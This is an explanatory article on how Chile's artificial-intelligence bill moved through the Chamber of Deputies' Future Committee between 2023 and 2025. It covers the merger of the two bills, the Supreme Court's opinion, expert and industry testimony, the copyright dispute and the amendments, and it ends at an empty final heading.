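# Chile's AI bill in the Chamber of Deputies' Future Committee, 2024–2025: hearings, amendments, votes and passage to the Senate

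## The two bills and how they came to be merged (April 2023 to mid-2024)

Chile's AI bill would be the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. It began as two bills in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Eight deputies filed one in April 2023, and the government of President Gabriel Boric sent the other in May 2024. The Chamber merged them, passed a much shorter text in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate, which has not finished considering it.

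The Chamber's Comisión de Futuro, Ciencias, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación (the Future Committee) did most of the work. It has 13 members and handles bills on science and technology. In August 2024 its chair was Eric Aedo, a Christian Democrat who had signed the 2023 bill. The Senate has a similarly named counterpart, the Comisión de Desafíos del Futuro (the Senate committee). That committee ran a panel of more than 120 AI specialists during 2023, but the bill didn't reach it until two years later.

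### How a bill moves through Congress

Legislators can introduce a bill as a motion, and the President can introduce one by sending a message to Congress. Under Chile's Constitution, only the President can introduce a bill that creates a public body or commits public money, so a motion that does either is inadmissible. Every bill gets a number, called its Boletín, and the last two digits indicate its subject. Both AI bills have numbers ending in 19, the code for science and technology.

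In the first chamber, a committee hears witnesses and votes on whether to legislate at all (approval in general). It then settles the wording article by article (approval in particular) and reports to the floor. The Finance Committee also examines any article that costs money. The full chamber then votes in general. If legislators or the government have filed amendments, the bill returns to the committee for a second report before the floor votes in particular. The other chamber repeats the sequence. According to *Traspaso de gobierno*, the handover report of Boric's science ministry (MinCiencia), the Chamber must then vote on any changes the Senate has made, after which the bill goes to the President or, if the two houses disagree, to a mixed committee of both.

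The President can speed up a bill by attaching an urgency, which sets a deadline of 30 days for "simple", 15 for "suma" and six for "immediate discussion". The Senate's list of bills ready for the floor, *Nómina de proyectos en estado de tabla* (Senado de Chile, 2026), includes an environmental bill under immediate discussion that had received a second committee report and a Finance Committee report and was awaiting its article-by-article vote. The AI bill had only simple urgency in its first months. The government withdrew and renewed that urgency on 10 July 2024, which restarted the 30-day deadline.

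### The deputies' motion

The motion, Boletín 15869-19, entered the Chamber on 24 April 2023 and went to the Future Committee two days later. Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Ficha Legislativa* (2023), a file from the Catholic University's medical faculty, lists the eight authors:

- Eric Aedo (Christian Democratic Party)
- Tomás Lagomarsino (independent)
- Karen Medina (Partido de la Gente)
- Cosme Mellado (Radical Party)
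- Erika Olivera (independent)
- Rubén Darío Oyarzo (Partido de la Gente)
- Marisela Santibáñez (Communist Party)
- Nelson Venegas (Socialist Party)

Nobody from UDI or RN, the two established parties of the right, signed it.

Lagomarsino and colleagues (2023) justified their bill, *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, partly by citing a Colombian judge's reliance on ChatGPT in a constitutional ruling that January and the Chilean prosecution service's announcement of an AI system to find patterns in criminal records. They wrote that they had based the bill on the European Union's AI regulation, which they mistakenly described as a law adopted in 2021. It was still a draft at the time, and the EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024.

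The AI Act classifies uses of AI as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable risk. It sets stricter requirements for riskier uses and bans those with unacceptable risk. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critique of the Chilean bill by two law scholars and a mathematician, notes that the 2021 draft of the Act did not account for generative AI. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Neither Chilean bill had such a chapter when filed.

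The motion had 15 articles. It defined AI by technique, as software that uses machine learning, logic and knowledge-based methods, or statistical estimation, search and optimisation. It banned four kinds of system: those used for subliminal manipulation, exploitation of people's age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and remote biometric identification in public places. Its text also listed eleven high-risk uses, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, access to public benefits, running the water and power supply, and border control. A catch-all clause covered anything equally dangerous.

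The bill centred on a National AI Commission. Anyone who wanted to develop, sell, distribute or use an AI system in Chile would first have had to apply to it, with full technical documentation. The Commission would have had 60 days to approve, reject or comment on the application. If it commented, the applicant would have had 30 days to reply, and the Commission another 30 to rule. For a high-risk system, it would have required, among other things, a risk management plan, automatic logs, and human oversight that included a button to switch the system off. A certificate would have lasted five years, and any substantial change to the system would have required a new application. The Commission would also have kept a public register of serious incidents and of all applications and their outcomes. Once someone reported an incident, everybody would have had to stop using the system while the Commission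 took up to 15 days to decide what to do about it.

The motion defined a user as any person or organisation that uses an AI system, with no exception for private use. Read literally, Article 6 therefore required a student to get prior authorisation before using ChatGPT, though the deputies presumably did not intend this.

The penalties were oddly uneven. Most breaches carried a flat fine of 200 UTM, whatever the company's size, or double that for hiding an incident or giving false information. But developing, selling or using a banned system carried a prison sentence in a range that starts at five years and a day under Chilean law.

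The *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* also gave the Commission sweeping powers but no parent ministry, members or budget, which only the President could have supplied. In an earlier draft, the science ministry was to create the Commission and the minister was to chair it. Its unpaid members would have been nominated by the Chamber's science committee, the Senate's science committee and the council of university rectors, two by each. The deputies removed these provisions before filing to keep the motion admissible, according to recital 14 of the final version.

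### The government bill

Boric's government sent its own bill, Boletín 16821-19, on 7 May 2024, two months after the European Parliament's vote on the AI Act. Eleven ministries sponsored it. Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024) has ten titles, 31 permanent articles and four transitory ones. (Amunátegui and colleagues give 32 permanent articles, and the President's covering message counts three transitory ones. The Supreme Court's count, 31 and four, matches the text.)

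The bill applied to providers who put AI systems on the Chilean market, organisations based in Chile that used them, and Chilean importers, distributors and representatives. It also applied to foreign providers and users whenever someone in Chile used the system's output. It exempted purely private use, as well as national defence systems, which the defence ministry would list in a confidential resolution. It also exempted research before a product's launch, except for tests in real conditions, and open-source components, unless a provider sold them as part of a high-risk system.

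The government took its definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Chile. The definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs. Those outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments. This covers what a system does rather than how engineers built it, so it should stay current longer than the motion's list of techniques, but it is also very broad.

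Eight principles applied to every operator:

- human intervention and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency and explainability
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being
- accountability
- consumer protection

The principles had little force of their own, because Article 24 did not include ignoring a principle among the breaches that could lead to a fine.

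The real machinery was the four risk levels.

| Risk level | What followed | Example | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A ban | Building a facial recognition database from images scraped off the internet | 20,000 UTM |
| High | Permission, subject to the duties in Article 8 | The bill gave no list; the motion's included hiring and credit scoring | 10,000 UTM |
| Limited | People should know they are dealing with a machine | A customer-service chatbot | 5,000 UTM |
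| No evident risk | The general principles only | A music recommender | None |

The chatbot is an illustration that fits the wording of Article 11. The music recommender comes from the government's launch text in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular* (2024), which contrasts it with an algorithm designed to influence emotions. A UTM was worth roughly 65,000 pesos in mid-2024, so the top fine was about 1.3 billion pesos (roughly US$1.4 million). That was a hundred times the motion's standard fine, but the government bill had no prison terms.

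Article 6 banned seven kinds of system:

- subliminal manipulation that leads people to harm their health
- exploitation of a person's or group's vulnerabilities, including systems that damage people's honour, integrity or sexual development, children's above all
- biometric categorisation by sensitive personal data, where it leads to harmful or discriminatory treatment
- social scoring with the same kind of result
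- real-time remote biometric identification in public places
- untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or closed-circuit cameras
- emotion recognition in criminal justice, border control, workplaces and schools

Some of these went further than the motion. The ban on social scoring, for instance, covered companies as well as public authorities. The most important exception was police facial recognition, where the government bill was more permissive. The motion allowed only Chile's two national police forces to use it, and only under a court order. The government bill required no court order and let security and prosecuting authorities in general use it to prevent, investigate or punish crimes, or to guard against threats to public security.

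High-risk systems had to meet seven requirements throughout their working life. Operators needed a regularly reviewed risk management process, suitable governance of training data, and technical documentation that showed compliance. The system had to log events while running, be transparent enough for its operators to interpret the output, allow trained people to supervise it, and be adequately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. An operator whose system fell short had to act at once to switch it off, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Organisations using such systems also had to monitor them after launch. People affected by a serious incident had to be notified within 72 hours, but reporting an incident to the authorities was voluntary.

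The bill defined high-risk systems as those posing a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers. It left the list of such systems to a regulation that the science ministry would issue within a year of the law's publication. A new Technical Advisory Council on AI would propose the list and update it at least every two years. According to the launch text, the council would define the risk levels, but under the bill it could only make proposals, and the ministry would decide. The science minister would chair the council. Its other members, all unpaid, would be eight representatives of ministries and agencies and seven people chosen by the minister: three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society.

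The President's bill assigned enforcement to the Data Protection Agency, which did not yet exist because Congress was still debating the bill to create it. In his message, the President justified the choice on the ground that every AI system runs on data. The agency could demand information, summon witnesses, handle complaints and impose the fines. The message also proposed a new department for technology and AI within the science ministry, a small item that later caused trouble in the Finance Committee.

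The rest of the bill was meant to encourage the industry. Public bodies could open regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new system under supervision for a limited time before launch, following an agreed plan. A company that kept to the plan in good faith could not be fined, though it still had to pay for any harm to third parties. Small firms got priority access, if the budget allowed, as well as training programmes and a consultative voice in the advisory council. The standards for high-risk systems could also be lighter for them. These measures take up two of the eight slides on the bill's rules in ICARE's *Proyecto de ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the science minister's slides of 31 May 2024. The last article changed copyright law to let anyone copy lawfully published works without payment or permission for statistical analysis of large volumes of data, which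 includes training AI models, unless the copying was a disguised way of exploiting the works.

### The Supreme Court's opinion

Congress must consult the Supreme Court on bills that affect the courts' powers. The day after the government bill arrived, the Chamber asked the court about one provision, Article 27, which covers how a company could challenge the agency's decisions. The court replied on 21 June 2024 in *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (Corte Suprema, 2024) and also commented on Articles 28 and 29, which cover civil claims for damage.

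They compared Article 27 with a model the Court had settled on in 2021. Chile has around 100 procedures for challenging administrative decisions, each with its own rules, and the Court wants fewer. The bill matched the model on most points. A court of appeals would hear the case, the company would have 15 days to file, and the court could suspend the agency's decision while the case was pending.

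The Court's objections were technical. The bill sent every case to the court where the claimant lived, while the Court's model offers a choice of courts, including the one where the authority acted. The judges also wanted claimants to have a chance to correct a defective filing. The bill allowed a further appeal to the Supreme Court without specifying what kind, and the judges would have preferred no ordinary appeal, only review for errors of law or procedure. On civil claims, they endorsed the fast-track procedure in Article 29 but found one clause of Article 28 unclear. It provided for a losing operator to publish the judgment when the judgment expressly ordered it, and the judges remarked that the same is true of anything a court orders.

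The opinion left the government's scheme intact. It did not assess whether the risk levels or the bans were wise, and nobody had requested such an assessment.

### One committee, two designs

The Future Committee now had two full AI bills that drew on the same European source but took opposite approaches to when the state should intervene. The motion required a public body to examine each system before anyone could use it. The government bill instead had companies classify their own systems, meet the duties for that level and answer to the agency if they got it wrong.

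The motion's approach needed a commission able to assess every AI system in the country within 60 days, which looks unworkable. The government's approach needed far less staff, but it left the most important decision, which systems counted as high-risk, to a later regulation. A company could tell from the motion whether its hiring software was high-risk, but under the government bill it had to wait for the regulation, and a later government could make the list as long or as short as it wanted.

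MinCiencia's handover report gives different reasons for the government's dislike of the motion. It describes a bill with an extensive glossary, and with principles and prohibitions that aimed to control harm without encouraging development, and it warns of compliance costs that start-ups could not afford. The texts of the two bills contradict part of this account. The motion defined seven terms and the government bill 25, and only the government bill had an article of principles. But the motion offered companies no help, and its authorisation procedure would have been a heavy burden for small ones.

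The ministry says the government chose to merge the bills so that two similar ones would not compete, but it gives no exact date. The Supreme Court's opinion in June still covered only the government bill, while Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Ficha Legislativa* (2024), updated on 1 August, listed the two as merged. The merged bill kept both numbers and the motion's filing date of April 2023, but its title no longer mentioned robotics.

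The merger did little to combine the contents of the two bills. The committee agreed to use the government's text as the base, which left out the other bill's National AI Commission, prior authorisations, public register and prison terms. Anyone who wanted to restore them would have had to propose amendments, and the Commission would have faced the same constitutional obstacle as before.

The motion's authors kept some influence. Four of them, Aedo, Lagomarsino, Olivera and Oyarzo, sat on the committee that would now rewrite the government's text, and Aedo chaired it. On 31 May 2024 the committee also agreed to include the testimony on the motion in its report on the merged bill, even though it had already set aside the motion's main idea. By MinCiencia's count, that testimony accounted for 24 of the 41 hearings in the general debate.

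## What witnesses told the committee (2023 to 2024)

The Future Committee took evidence on the motion in 2023 and on the government bill in 2024. Accounts differ on how many people it heard. The science minister's slides from ICARE give about 100 experts over eight months on the motion alone, while Amunátegui and colleagues count more than 35 participants across both years. Most likely, the minister counted individuals and Amunátegui and colleagues counted organisations. The science ministry later counted 41 hearings, 24 of them on the motion, which fits the lower figure if each hearing was one organisation's appearance. But the minister's slide also gives more than 100 specialists for the Senate's separate panel, so the minister may have used one round number for both.

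### The 2023 hearings: permits or punishment

Gonzalo Acuña, an engineer at the University of Santiago who has worked on neural networks since the 1990s, spoke on 27 September 2023. He approved of the motion's aim but little else in it. His slides, *Proyecto en trámite sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (Acuña, 2023), go through the motion article by article and draw on conversations with colleagues in his department.

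Acuña began with the definition of AI. The motion listed techniques, and he thought a fixed list was a poor way to define a field that changes so fast. He also argued that the definition was so broad that a program built entirely with statistical tools could count as AI. He was right, since the list included statistical estimation. The definition of "developer" was too broad as well, because it could cover any student writing a software thesis.

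Acuña objected mainly to the National AI Commission, which would have had to authorise every system. Suppliers constantly retrain their models, change their datasets and fix faults, and he asked whether the Commission would have to approve each modification, every week or every month. The motion required a new application only after a substantial change, which weakens the objection, but someone would still have had to decide which changes were substantial. He doubted that the Commission could ever acquire the expertise to judge the enormous systems from abroad. He also saw little sense in a five-year certificate, since the system would probably be obsolete before the certificate expired.

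Acuña expected an authorisation to take three to six months, a reasonable estimate since the motion's deadlines added up to as much as 120 days. He argued that foreign competitors without such obstacles would take the market in the meantime, and that small start-ups with fairly simple products would suffer most or leave Chile. His argument about competitors is more convincing for exports than for domestic sales, because a foreign company would have needed the same authorisation to sell in Chile.

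He wanted the committee to drop the Commission, define what counts as an offence, and punish developers after someone had reported real harm. He said "development" should cover only organisations that put systems into productive use, and that university prototypes should stay under the universities' own ethics committees, with proper funding. He also asked for compulsory teaching about AI at every level of education, so that people could learn to protect themselves, and for a bill that promoted the use of AI to address local problems.

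The weakness of waiting for harm is that the injured person has to notice the harm and know whom to blame. María Paz Hermosilla's evidence on 16 October 2023 suggested that this would often be difficult. She directs GobLab, a laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University that studies how the Chilean state uses data and algorithms. In *Uso responsable de inteligencia artificial en Chile*, she reported that automated systems already shaped public decisions affecting people's lives, and that 80% of the systems her lab had detected were opaque. About 78% used personal data, and 76% were part of an agency's core services rather than its internal administration.

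Hermosilla first asked Congress to prioritise a different bill, the data protection reform it was still debating. The reform would require organisations to disclose automated decisions and carry out impact assessments in several situations. It would also let people object to automated decisions, obtain an explanation and learn about the logic behind them. Only 53% of the systems in GobLab's public register were described as AI, so a law limited to AI might miss many automated decisions that a data protection law would cover. Congress passed the reform in 2024.

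For AI itself, she proposed an accountability model in which organisations identify and reduce risks beforehand and answer for the effects afterwards. She also wanted to require statistical fairness measurements for any use that affects people. These compare a system's results across groups to see whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one of them. Her lab, GobLab, had already made such measurements with the Instituto de Previsión Social, the state benefits agency, on models that predict which people will fail to collect their payments. GobLab had an interest in such a requirement because it develops tools for this work, though the platform it was building was to be open source.

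Hermosilla also agreed with Claudia López, a researcher at Federico Santa María Technical University and the Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (CENIA), that some AI systems systematically harm more vulnerable groups. Both wanted the AI commission to have adequate resources and members from several disciplines, while Acuña wanted to abolish it.

The government bill of May 2024 required no prior authorisation, which was what Acuña wanted. But it imposed duties that applied before any harm occurred, which was closer to what Hermosilla had asked for.

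### The breadth of the definition and the risk levels

In 2024 the argument moved on to those duties. Amunátegui and colleagues summarise the evidence of five witnesses:

- Amazon
- the Asociación Latinoamericana de Internet (ALAI), which represents internet companies
- the Council for Transparency, the public body that oversees access to government information
- Rodrigo Durán of CENIA
- Carlos Amunátegui, a law professor at the Catholic University and one of the study's own authors

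The study opposes the bill and presents this evidence as a list of faults, so it probably understates whatever the witnesses liked. It also reports that civil-society organisations took part, but cites no digital-rights group. The case for stronger protection described below therefore comes mostly from artists, academics and the government.

Amazon and Durán said the categories of unacceptable and high risk were too broad. The bill left the list of high-risk systems to a later regulation, so a company could not easily rule out that its product would be classed as high-risk. Amunátegui complained that the bill contained unnecessary definitions, and the study gives the example of several biometric terms that could be merged. The definition of AI was also criticized in the hearings for putting very different technologies under one set of rules, which would regulate some too heavily and others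 too lightly.

There is still a good case for a broad definition. The OECD definition in the government bill avoids the list of techniques that Acuña had attacked in the motion, and it matches definitions used abroad. In the launch text from Radio Nuevo Mundo, the government presented its use of European, OECD and UNESCO material as a way to keep Chile's rules compatible with those of other countries. However, a 2024 expert consultation by the Library of Congress, which Amunátegui and colleagues cite as Roberts, found that the bill borrowed European terms with no counterpart in Chilean law.

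The Council for Transparency warned that the bill would place needless restrictions on systems the public was already using. The study also records a fear that companies would face a long, understaffed approval process that was too slow for the pace of AI development. That criticism applies much more to the motion than to the government bill. In a 2025 presentation to the committee, the science ministry replied that the bill required no prior authorisation, only compliance with certain duties for high-risk uses, and the bill's text supports this.

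The reply did not end businesses' concerns. Participants at a Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS) meeting worried that the bill's wording could be read as a ban on AI, according to the minutes, *Minuta Comité de Apoyo legislativo junio 2025* (2025). Camila Aguayo, an adviser to the science minister, answered that the bill adapted the European model to Chile, and she invited comments. CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, describes three working groups that the ministry led alongside the hearings, one with industry and the others with parliamentary advisers and Senate experts.

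### Models with many uses

Durán raised a more fundamental problem with the risk levels. A single model can have many uses, so it may not fit any one level. A language model that drafts advertisements, for example, poses little danger, but an employer could use the same model to screen job applications.

One answer to Durán's objection is to classify each use rather than the model. The advertiser and the employer would then have different duties despite having bought the same product. This works well for harms that depend on the setting, but less well for faults built into the model during training, which an employer cannot see or repair. The EU had dealt with such faults by writing separate rules for general-purpose models. The government bill had no such rules, so Durán had identified a real gap in it.

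He also criticised two of the bill's eight principles. He thought the accountability principle was very wide and that the interoperability requirement, which the bill placed under privacy and data governance, could restrict the development of AI. The Council for Transparency and Amunátegui thought the transparency and explainability principle had too little detail to apply. The government bill set no fine for breaching a principle, so a vague one would have given people little protection, although broad principles can guide regulators in situations that legislators didn't foresee.

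### Overlap with existing law

Amazon and the Council for Transparency warned that the bill could duplicate or contradict laws already in force. Chile had recently passed laws on cybercrime (2022), financial technology (2023) and cybersecurity (2024), as well as the data protection reform. Regulators were also dealing with AI under their existing powers. The consumer agency, Sernac, had issued guidance on AI and consumer protection, and the financial regulator had consulted on rules for AI in investment advice and algorithmic trading. A financial company might have had to satisfy several authorities about the same AI system.

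The Council had a particular interest in the subject because, as Hermosilla told the committee, by October 2023 it was preparing a binding instruction on algorithmic transparency for public bodies. It had run a pilot in 2022 in which agencies published each system's purpose, an outline of how it worked, the kinds of personal data it used and whether people could complain.

The case for a general law is that sector rules leave gaps. Data protection law, for instance, isn't designed to decide whether a company may sell software that manipulates people subliminally. At the Santiago Chamber of Commerce, Aguayo argued that a common framework would give companies legal certainty and align Chile with international standards. That argument is reasonable only if the law makes clear which authority prevails when two sets of rules conflict. Otherwise, the framework would itself create some legal uncertainty.

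### Who pays for harm, and who enforces the rules

ALAI expected the bill to overload AI operators with administrative work and create legal uncertainty, especially through its risk categories and its rules on civil liability. A company unsure whether its system was high-risk would also be unsure which duties a court might find it had broken.

People harmed by an AI system usually know much less than its operator about how it works, and a slow or expensive lawsuit may cost more than they could win. The bill gave them a fast-track civil procedure, which the Corte Suprema endorsed. Acuña's earlier proposal to replace prior supervision with punishment after the event also depended on courts being able to establish responsibility. If Congress weakened both supervision and the liability rules, victims would have little protection.

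Durán also complained that the bill gave the Data Protection Agency wide new enforcement powers without a clear increase in its budget. The agency did not yet exist, so it would have had to learn to police AI while setting itself up to police the use of personal data. A year earlier, Hermosilla and López had made much the same point about the motion's commission.

The Library of Congress consultation found that the conditions for enforcing the ban on unacceptable-risk systems were not in place, partly because trained staff might be lacking. It also raised the possibility that companies that could not afford to comply would not declare that they used AI. This was a serious problem because the bill let companies classify their own systems and report incidents voluntarily, so the agency might hear of a dangerous system only when somebody complained. Roberts recommended more audits and direct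 reports to the agency so that it could act before complaints arrived.

The government preferred an existing institutional plan to a second new regulator, which was sensible for a country with few specialists. It explained that the agency was suitable because every AI system runs on data, but Amunátegui and colleagues record no government reply to the question about money.

Durán also objected to the makeup of the Technical Advisory Council on AI, given its role in proposing the list of high-risk systems, the most consequential decision the bill left open. A council could revise the list much faster than Congress could amend a law, and could bring in expertise from outside the ministry. But the science minister was free to ignore its proposals, so its independence would have mattered less than the minister's willingness to listen. By the end of the committee stage, the bill no longer included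 the council.

### Copyright and training data

The most heated dispute was over Article 71 T, the government bill's copyright exception for statistical analysis, which would have let developers train AI models on published works for free. The exception covered adaptation, distribution and communication to the public as well as copying.

Christian Torres, executive director of the Unión Nacional de Artistas, presented the artists' case in a set of slides. His organisation brings together unions, guilds and rights-management societies from across the arts. Torres argued that the bill regulated what AI systems produced, and some of what happened inside them, but not what went into them. He said companies could use music, books and pictures for free to build multimillion-dollar businesses. He also noted that the culture ministry was not among the bill's sponsors.

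Torres's best argument was that the article defined neither "statistical analysis" nor the "disguised exploitation" that it ruled out. An artist who suspected a company of breaking the rule would have had no clear test to apply, and Torres thought enforcement would be impossible. His comparison of the article's dangers to Napster and Sci-Hub was weaker, because both became notorious for giving people the works themselves, which an exception confined to analysis would not allow. He also claimed that only foreign companies would benefit because Chile had no AI development, but the science minister's slides from ICARE put the country's commitments to AI research at about 90 billion pesos over ten years. Foreign companies would still have been among the main beneficiaries, as they train most of the largest models.

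Torres asked for a balance between innovation and fair payment, and for the culture ministry to be involved. Article 71 T did not let owners opt their works out of this kind of use, and he pointed out that European rules do.

Fernando Silva Cunich, legal adviser to the record industry's international federation, IFPI, addressed the committee in August 2024. IFPI represents about 8,000 producers in more than 70 countries. Silva said Chile did not have to choose between copyright and technical progress, and he gave examples of AI already helping musicians, including the Beatles' *Now and Then*. He also told the committee that the motion, which several of its members had signed, listed the protection of intellectual property among its aims, but that the article in the merged bill did the opposite.

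His main legal argument relied on the "three-step test", which international copyright treaties apply to exceptions. An exception must be limited to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Article 71 T looks vulnerable on the first step, because it applied to anyone analysing a large number of works for almost any purpose. Silva argued on the second step that AI companies were using protected recordings to generate content that could compete directly with them. The ban on disguised exploitation might exclude such cases, but Torres had found that phrase undefined.

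Silva wanted owners to keep the right to authorise the use of their works and to be paid for it. He also asked for a legal duty on AI developers to record and disclose the protected works they used in training. The government could have granted this and still kept an exception. Without such records, an owner can't tell whether a company has used a song, let alone bring a claim. Silva said the duty was technically feasible and cited the record-keeping and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act as a precedent. He wanted it to cover every organisation involved and every stage of development, including work done in other jurisdictions. A small Chilean agency would have found it hard to enforce the duty against a company training its models in California.

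The exception deserves a fuller defence than the government gave it. A developer can't realistically negotiate with the owner of every work in a dataset of millions, and a licensing system would favour companies rich enough to pay, putting Chilean researchers and start-ups at a disadvantage. Training also differs from ordinary copying because its purpose is to extract patterns from many works together. Silva accepted the broad exceptions in Japan and Singapore as precedents, but stressed that they were the only ones. He added that Britain, Hong Kong and South Africa had backed away from creating or widening exceptions.

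According to Silva, the President's message gave no reasons for the article. His slides quote the government as calling it a cutting-edge proposal that drew on the European Union, but also as admitting that the subject was "very complicated" and that it had doubted whether to include the article. These quotations come from an opponent and lack context. The European comparison was at best half right, because EU law lets companies mine works for commercial purposes but allows owners to opt out.

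The companies that train models stood to gain most from Article 71 T, yet the summary by Amunátegui and colleagues attributes no copyright argument to Amazon or ALAI. The rights holders were organised and had a specific demand. The Asociación Nacional de la Prensa (2026), which represents newspaper and magazine publishers, says deputies on the committee joined them in objecting to the original wording. The government then offered to limit the exception to non-profit scientific research and let authors opt out, but the committee still rejected it. SCD (2026), the music authors' society, says the rejection was unanimous.

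## How the text was amended and voted (late 2024 to October 2025)

The government kept changing its own bill after the hearings. Amunátegui and colleagues count five rounds of government amendments in the Chamber but don't date them. One round probably included the offer to limit the copyright exception to non-profit research. Another came in August 2025, three months after the Future Committee first approved the bill.

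### From committee to floor and back

The Future Committee approved the bill in May 2025, according to CCS's *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, slides that the science ministry prepared for businesses the following month. The slides list the remaining steps as the Finance Committee, a floor debate and vote, and the Senate. The Chamber had hoped to move quickly, and Secretaría GRULAC UIP's *El papel de los parlamentos en la configuración de nuestro futuro digital* (2025), a conference report for parliamentarians, mentions preparations for a final floor debate in June.

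That debate was delayed, and on 26 June Camila Aguayo was still explaining the bill at the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS) to companies including the retailer Cencosud, the mining company SQM and the phone maker Xiaomi. According to CCS's *Minuta de Reunión* (2025), she was open to discussing the liability rules at later stages, so the ministry evidently didn't regard the committee's text as final. The Finance Committee then had trouble with the proposed department for technology and AI in the science ministry.

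The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the Chamber approved the bill on 4 August 2025 and that it then went to the Future Committee. That order makes sense if the August vote was the approval in general and the bill then went back for a second report. The government did file amendments that month. On 30 September the law firm ECIJA described the bill as still before the committee, with only simple urgency (*AI bill moves forward in Chile*, 2025).

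The Chamber passed the bill two weeks later, on 13 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Chamber of Deputies passed Bill regulating Artificial Intelligence systems, including design requirements*, an entry in an online tracker of digital regulation. The entry doesn't give a separate date for the bill's dispatch to the Senate, which may have come the same day or shortly after.

The dates are much better documented than the votes. Digital Policy Alert, Amunátegui and colleagues and CADE Project's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* all describe the bill's progress but give no vote tallies or party positions. It is therefore unclear how large the majority was or whether the right-wing parties UDI and RN supported the merged bill. The only result on record is the Future Committee's reportedly unanimous rejection of the copyright exception.

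Almost all the recorded arguments from this stage come from the government. The science minister, Aldo Valle, argued that Chile was not deciding whether to use AI but "under which rules it will be used", and promised "protected rights, enabled innovation, and public trust". These remarks did not answer the witnesses who had criticised the bill, who had mostly accepted that Chile would use AI and had asked whether the proposed rules were clear, affordable and enforceable.

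### What the Chamber removed

The Chamber's text has six titles, 18 permanent articles and one transitory article, compared with ten titles and 31 permanent articles in the government bill. The amendments also added material, so they probably cut more than the net reduction shows. No published comparison accounts for every missing article, but the main deletions can be traced.

| Provision in the government bill | What happened to it | When |
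|---|---|---|
| Copyright exception for statistical analysis | The Future Committee voted it down, unanimously according to SCD | During the committee's work on the bill |
| Technical Advisory Council on AI | Removed, by an unknown route | Between June and October 2025 |
| Enforcement by the Data Protection Agency | Disputed | If removed, probably between June and October 2025 |
| Special rules on civil claims | Possibly removed | Unknown |

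In its June slides, the ministry still included the council, describing it as a group of experts from several sectors who would advise the ministry. Amunátegui and colleagues confirm that the council was removed during the bill's first reading, which ended in October. ECIJA's article still mentioned it on 30 September. If the article was up to date, the council was removed in the last two weeks of the first reading, but ECIJA's summary follows the original bill so closely that it may not reflect later amendments.

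It is also unclear whether the government withdrew the council, deputies voted it down or the article fell short of a required quorum. The council's members were to be unpaid, so saving money was probably not the main reason for removing it. Its removal meant that small companies lost the say in the council that the ministry had planned to give them by consulting an existing advisory body for small businesses. The council was also meant to propose the high-risk list. If the Chamber kept the plan to set that list by regulation, the science ministry would have to write it without the council's proposals.

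The government bill gave enforcement to the Data Protection Agency and never proposed creating a dedicated authority. Yet CADE Project reports that "a dedicated enforcement authority" did not advance. It may mean that deputies removed the agency's powers over AI, or it may have described the original bill loosely.

Two other accounts name the agency as the enforcer, but neither is good evidence about the final text. ECIJA wrote its account before the October vote. Lawwwing, a company blog, must be describing an earlier version, because it cites a right to sue under Article 28 and the Chamber's text has only 18 permanent articles.

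Amunátegui and colleagues provide better, though indirect, evidence. In one sentence they criticise both the agency's wide new powers and the council's membership. They note in a footnote that the Chamber had removed the council but add no such note about the agency, which suggests that the agency's powers survived. But their outline of the Chamber's text mentions breaches and penalties and no institutions, which fits CADE Project's account better.

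A quorum failure could explain why some enforcement provisions were rejected, although none of these accounts reports one. Under Chile's Constitution, rules on the powers of the courts need a majority of all serving deputies, not just of those who vote, so an article can fail with more votes for it than against. This requirement applied to the bill's procedure for challenging a fine in a court of appeals.

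The fast-track civil claims are also missing from the same outline. Deputies may have dropped these claims, since businesses had objected to the liability rules and Aguayo had offered to discuss them. If so, victims would have to sue under ordinary civil law, which normally requires them to prove fault as well as harm.

### What the Chamber added

The August amendments tied the bill to the National Data Centres Plan, the government's programme for developing that industry. According to CADE Project, the amendments also recognised the state's role in enabling AI infrastructure and called for AI literacy programmes. These programmes seem to fall short of the compulsory teaching Gonzalo Acuña had proposed.

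Article 1 shows the change. The government had presented the bill's purpose as promoting AI that respects fundamental rights in the face of the harm certain uses may cause. The Chamber's Article 1 instead begins with regulating the uses of AI and promoting its creation, development, innovation and implementation. It calls for sustainable and ethical development that serves people and respects democracy and the rule of law. A second paragraph commits the state to promoting AI and the infrastructure it needs, while upholding constitutional rights and working to eliminate arbitrary discrimination.

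This gave the state a broader aim but few new means of pursuing it. Amunátegui and colleagues point out that no later article explains how the state would promote AI or build the infrastructure. A company could not obtain a data centre permit or a subsidy under Article 1.

Deputies also strengthened the rules on synthetic content. Systems that generate audio, images, video or text would have to label the material or disclose that AI had created or altered it. This goes beyond the government bill's rule for chatbots because it also covers people who receive a system's output without using the system, such as a voter who hears a cloned voice in a campaign message. Labeling wouldn't determine whether a harmful imitation is lawful. A separate bill, Boletín 17795-19, deals with creating and spreading realistic AI imitations of people's faces, bodies and voices.

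The Council for Transparency gained a wider mandate under Law 20.285 on access to public information. Since that law mainly concerns public bodies, the change probably matters most for AI used by the state, and it would be a weak basis for supervising a private bank or employer.

### The rules that remained

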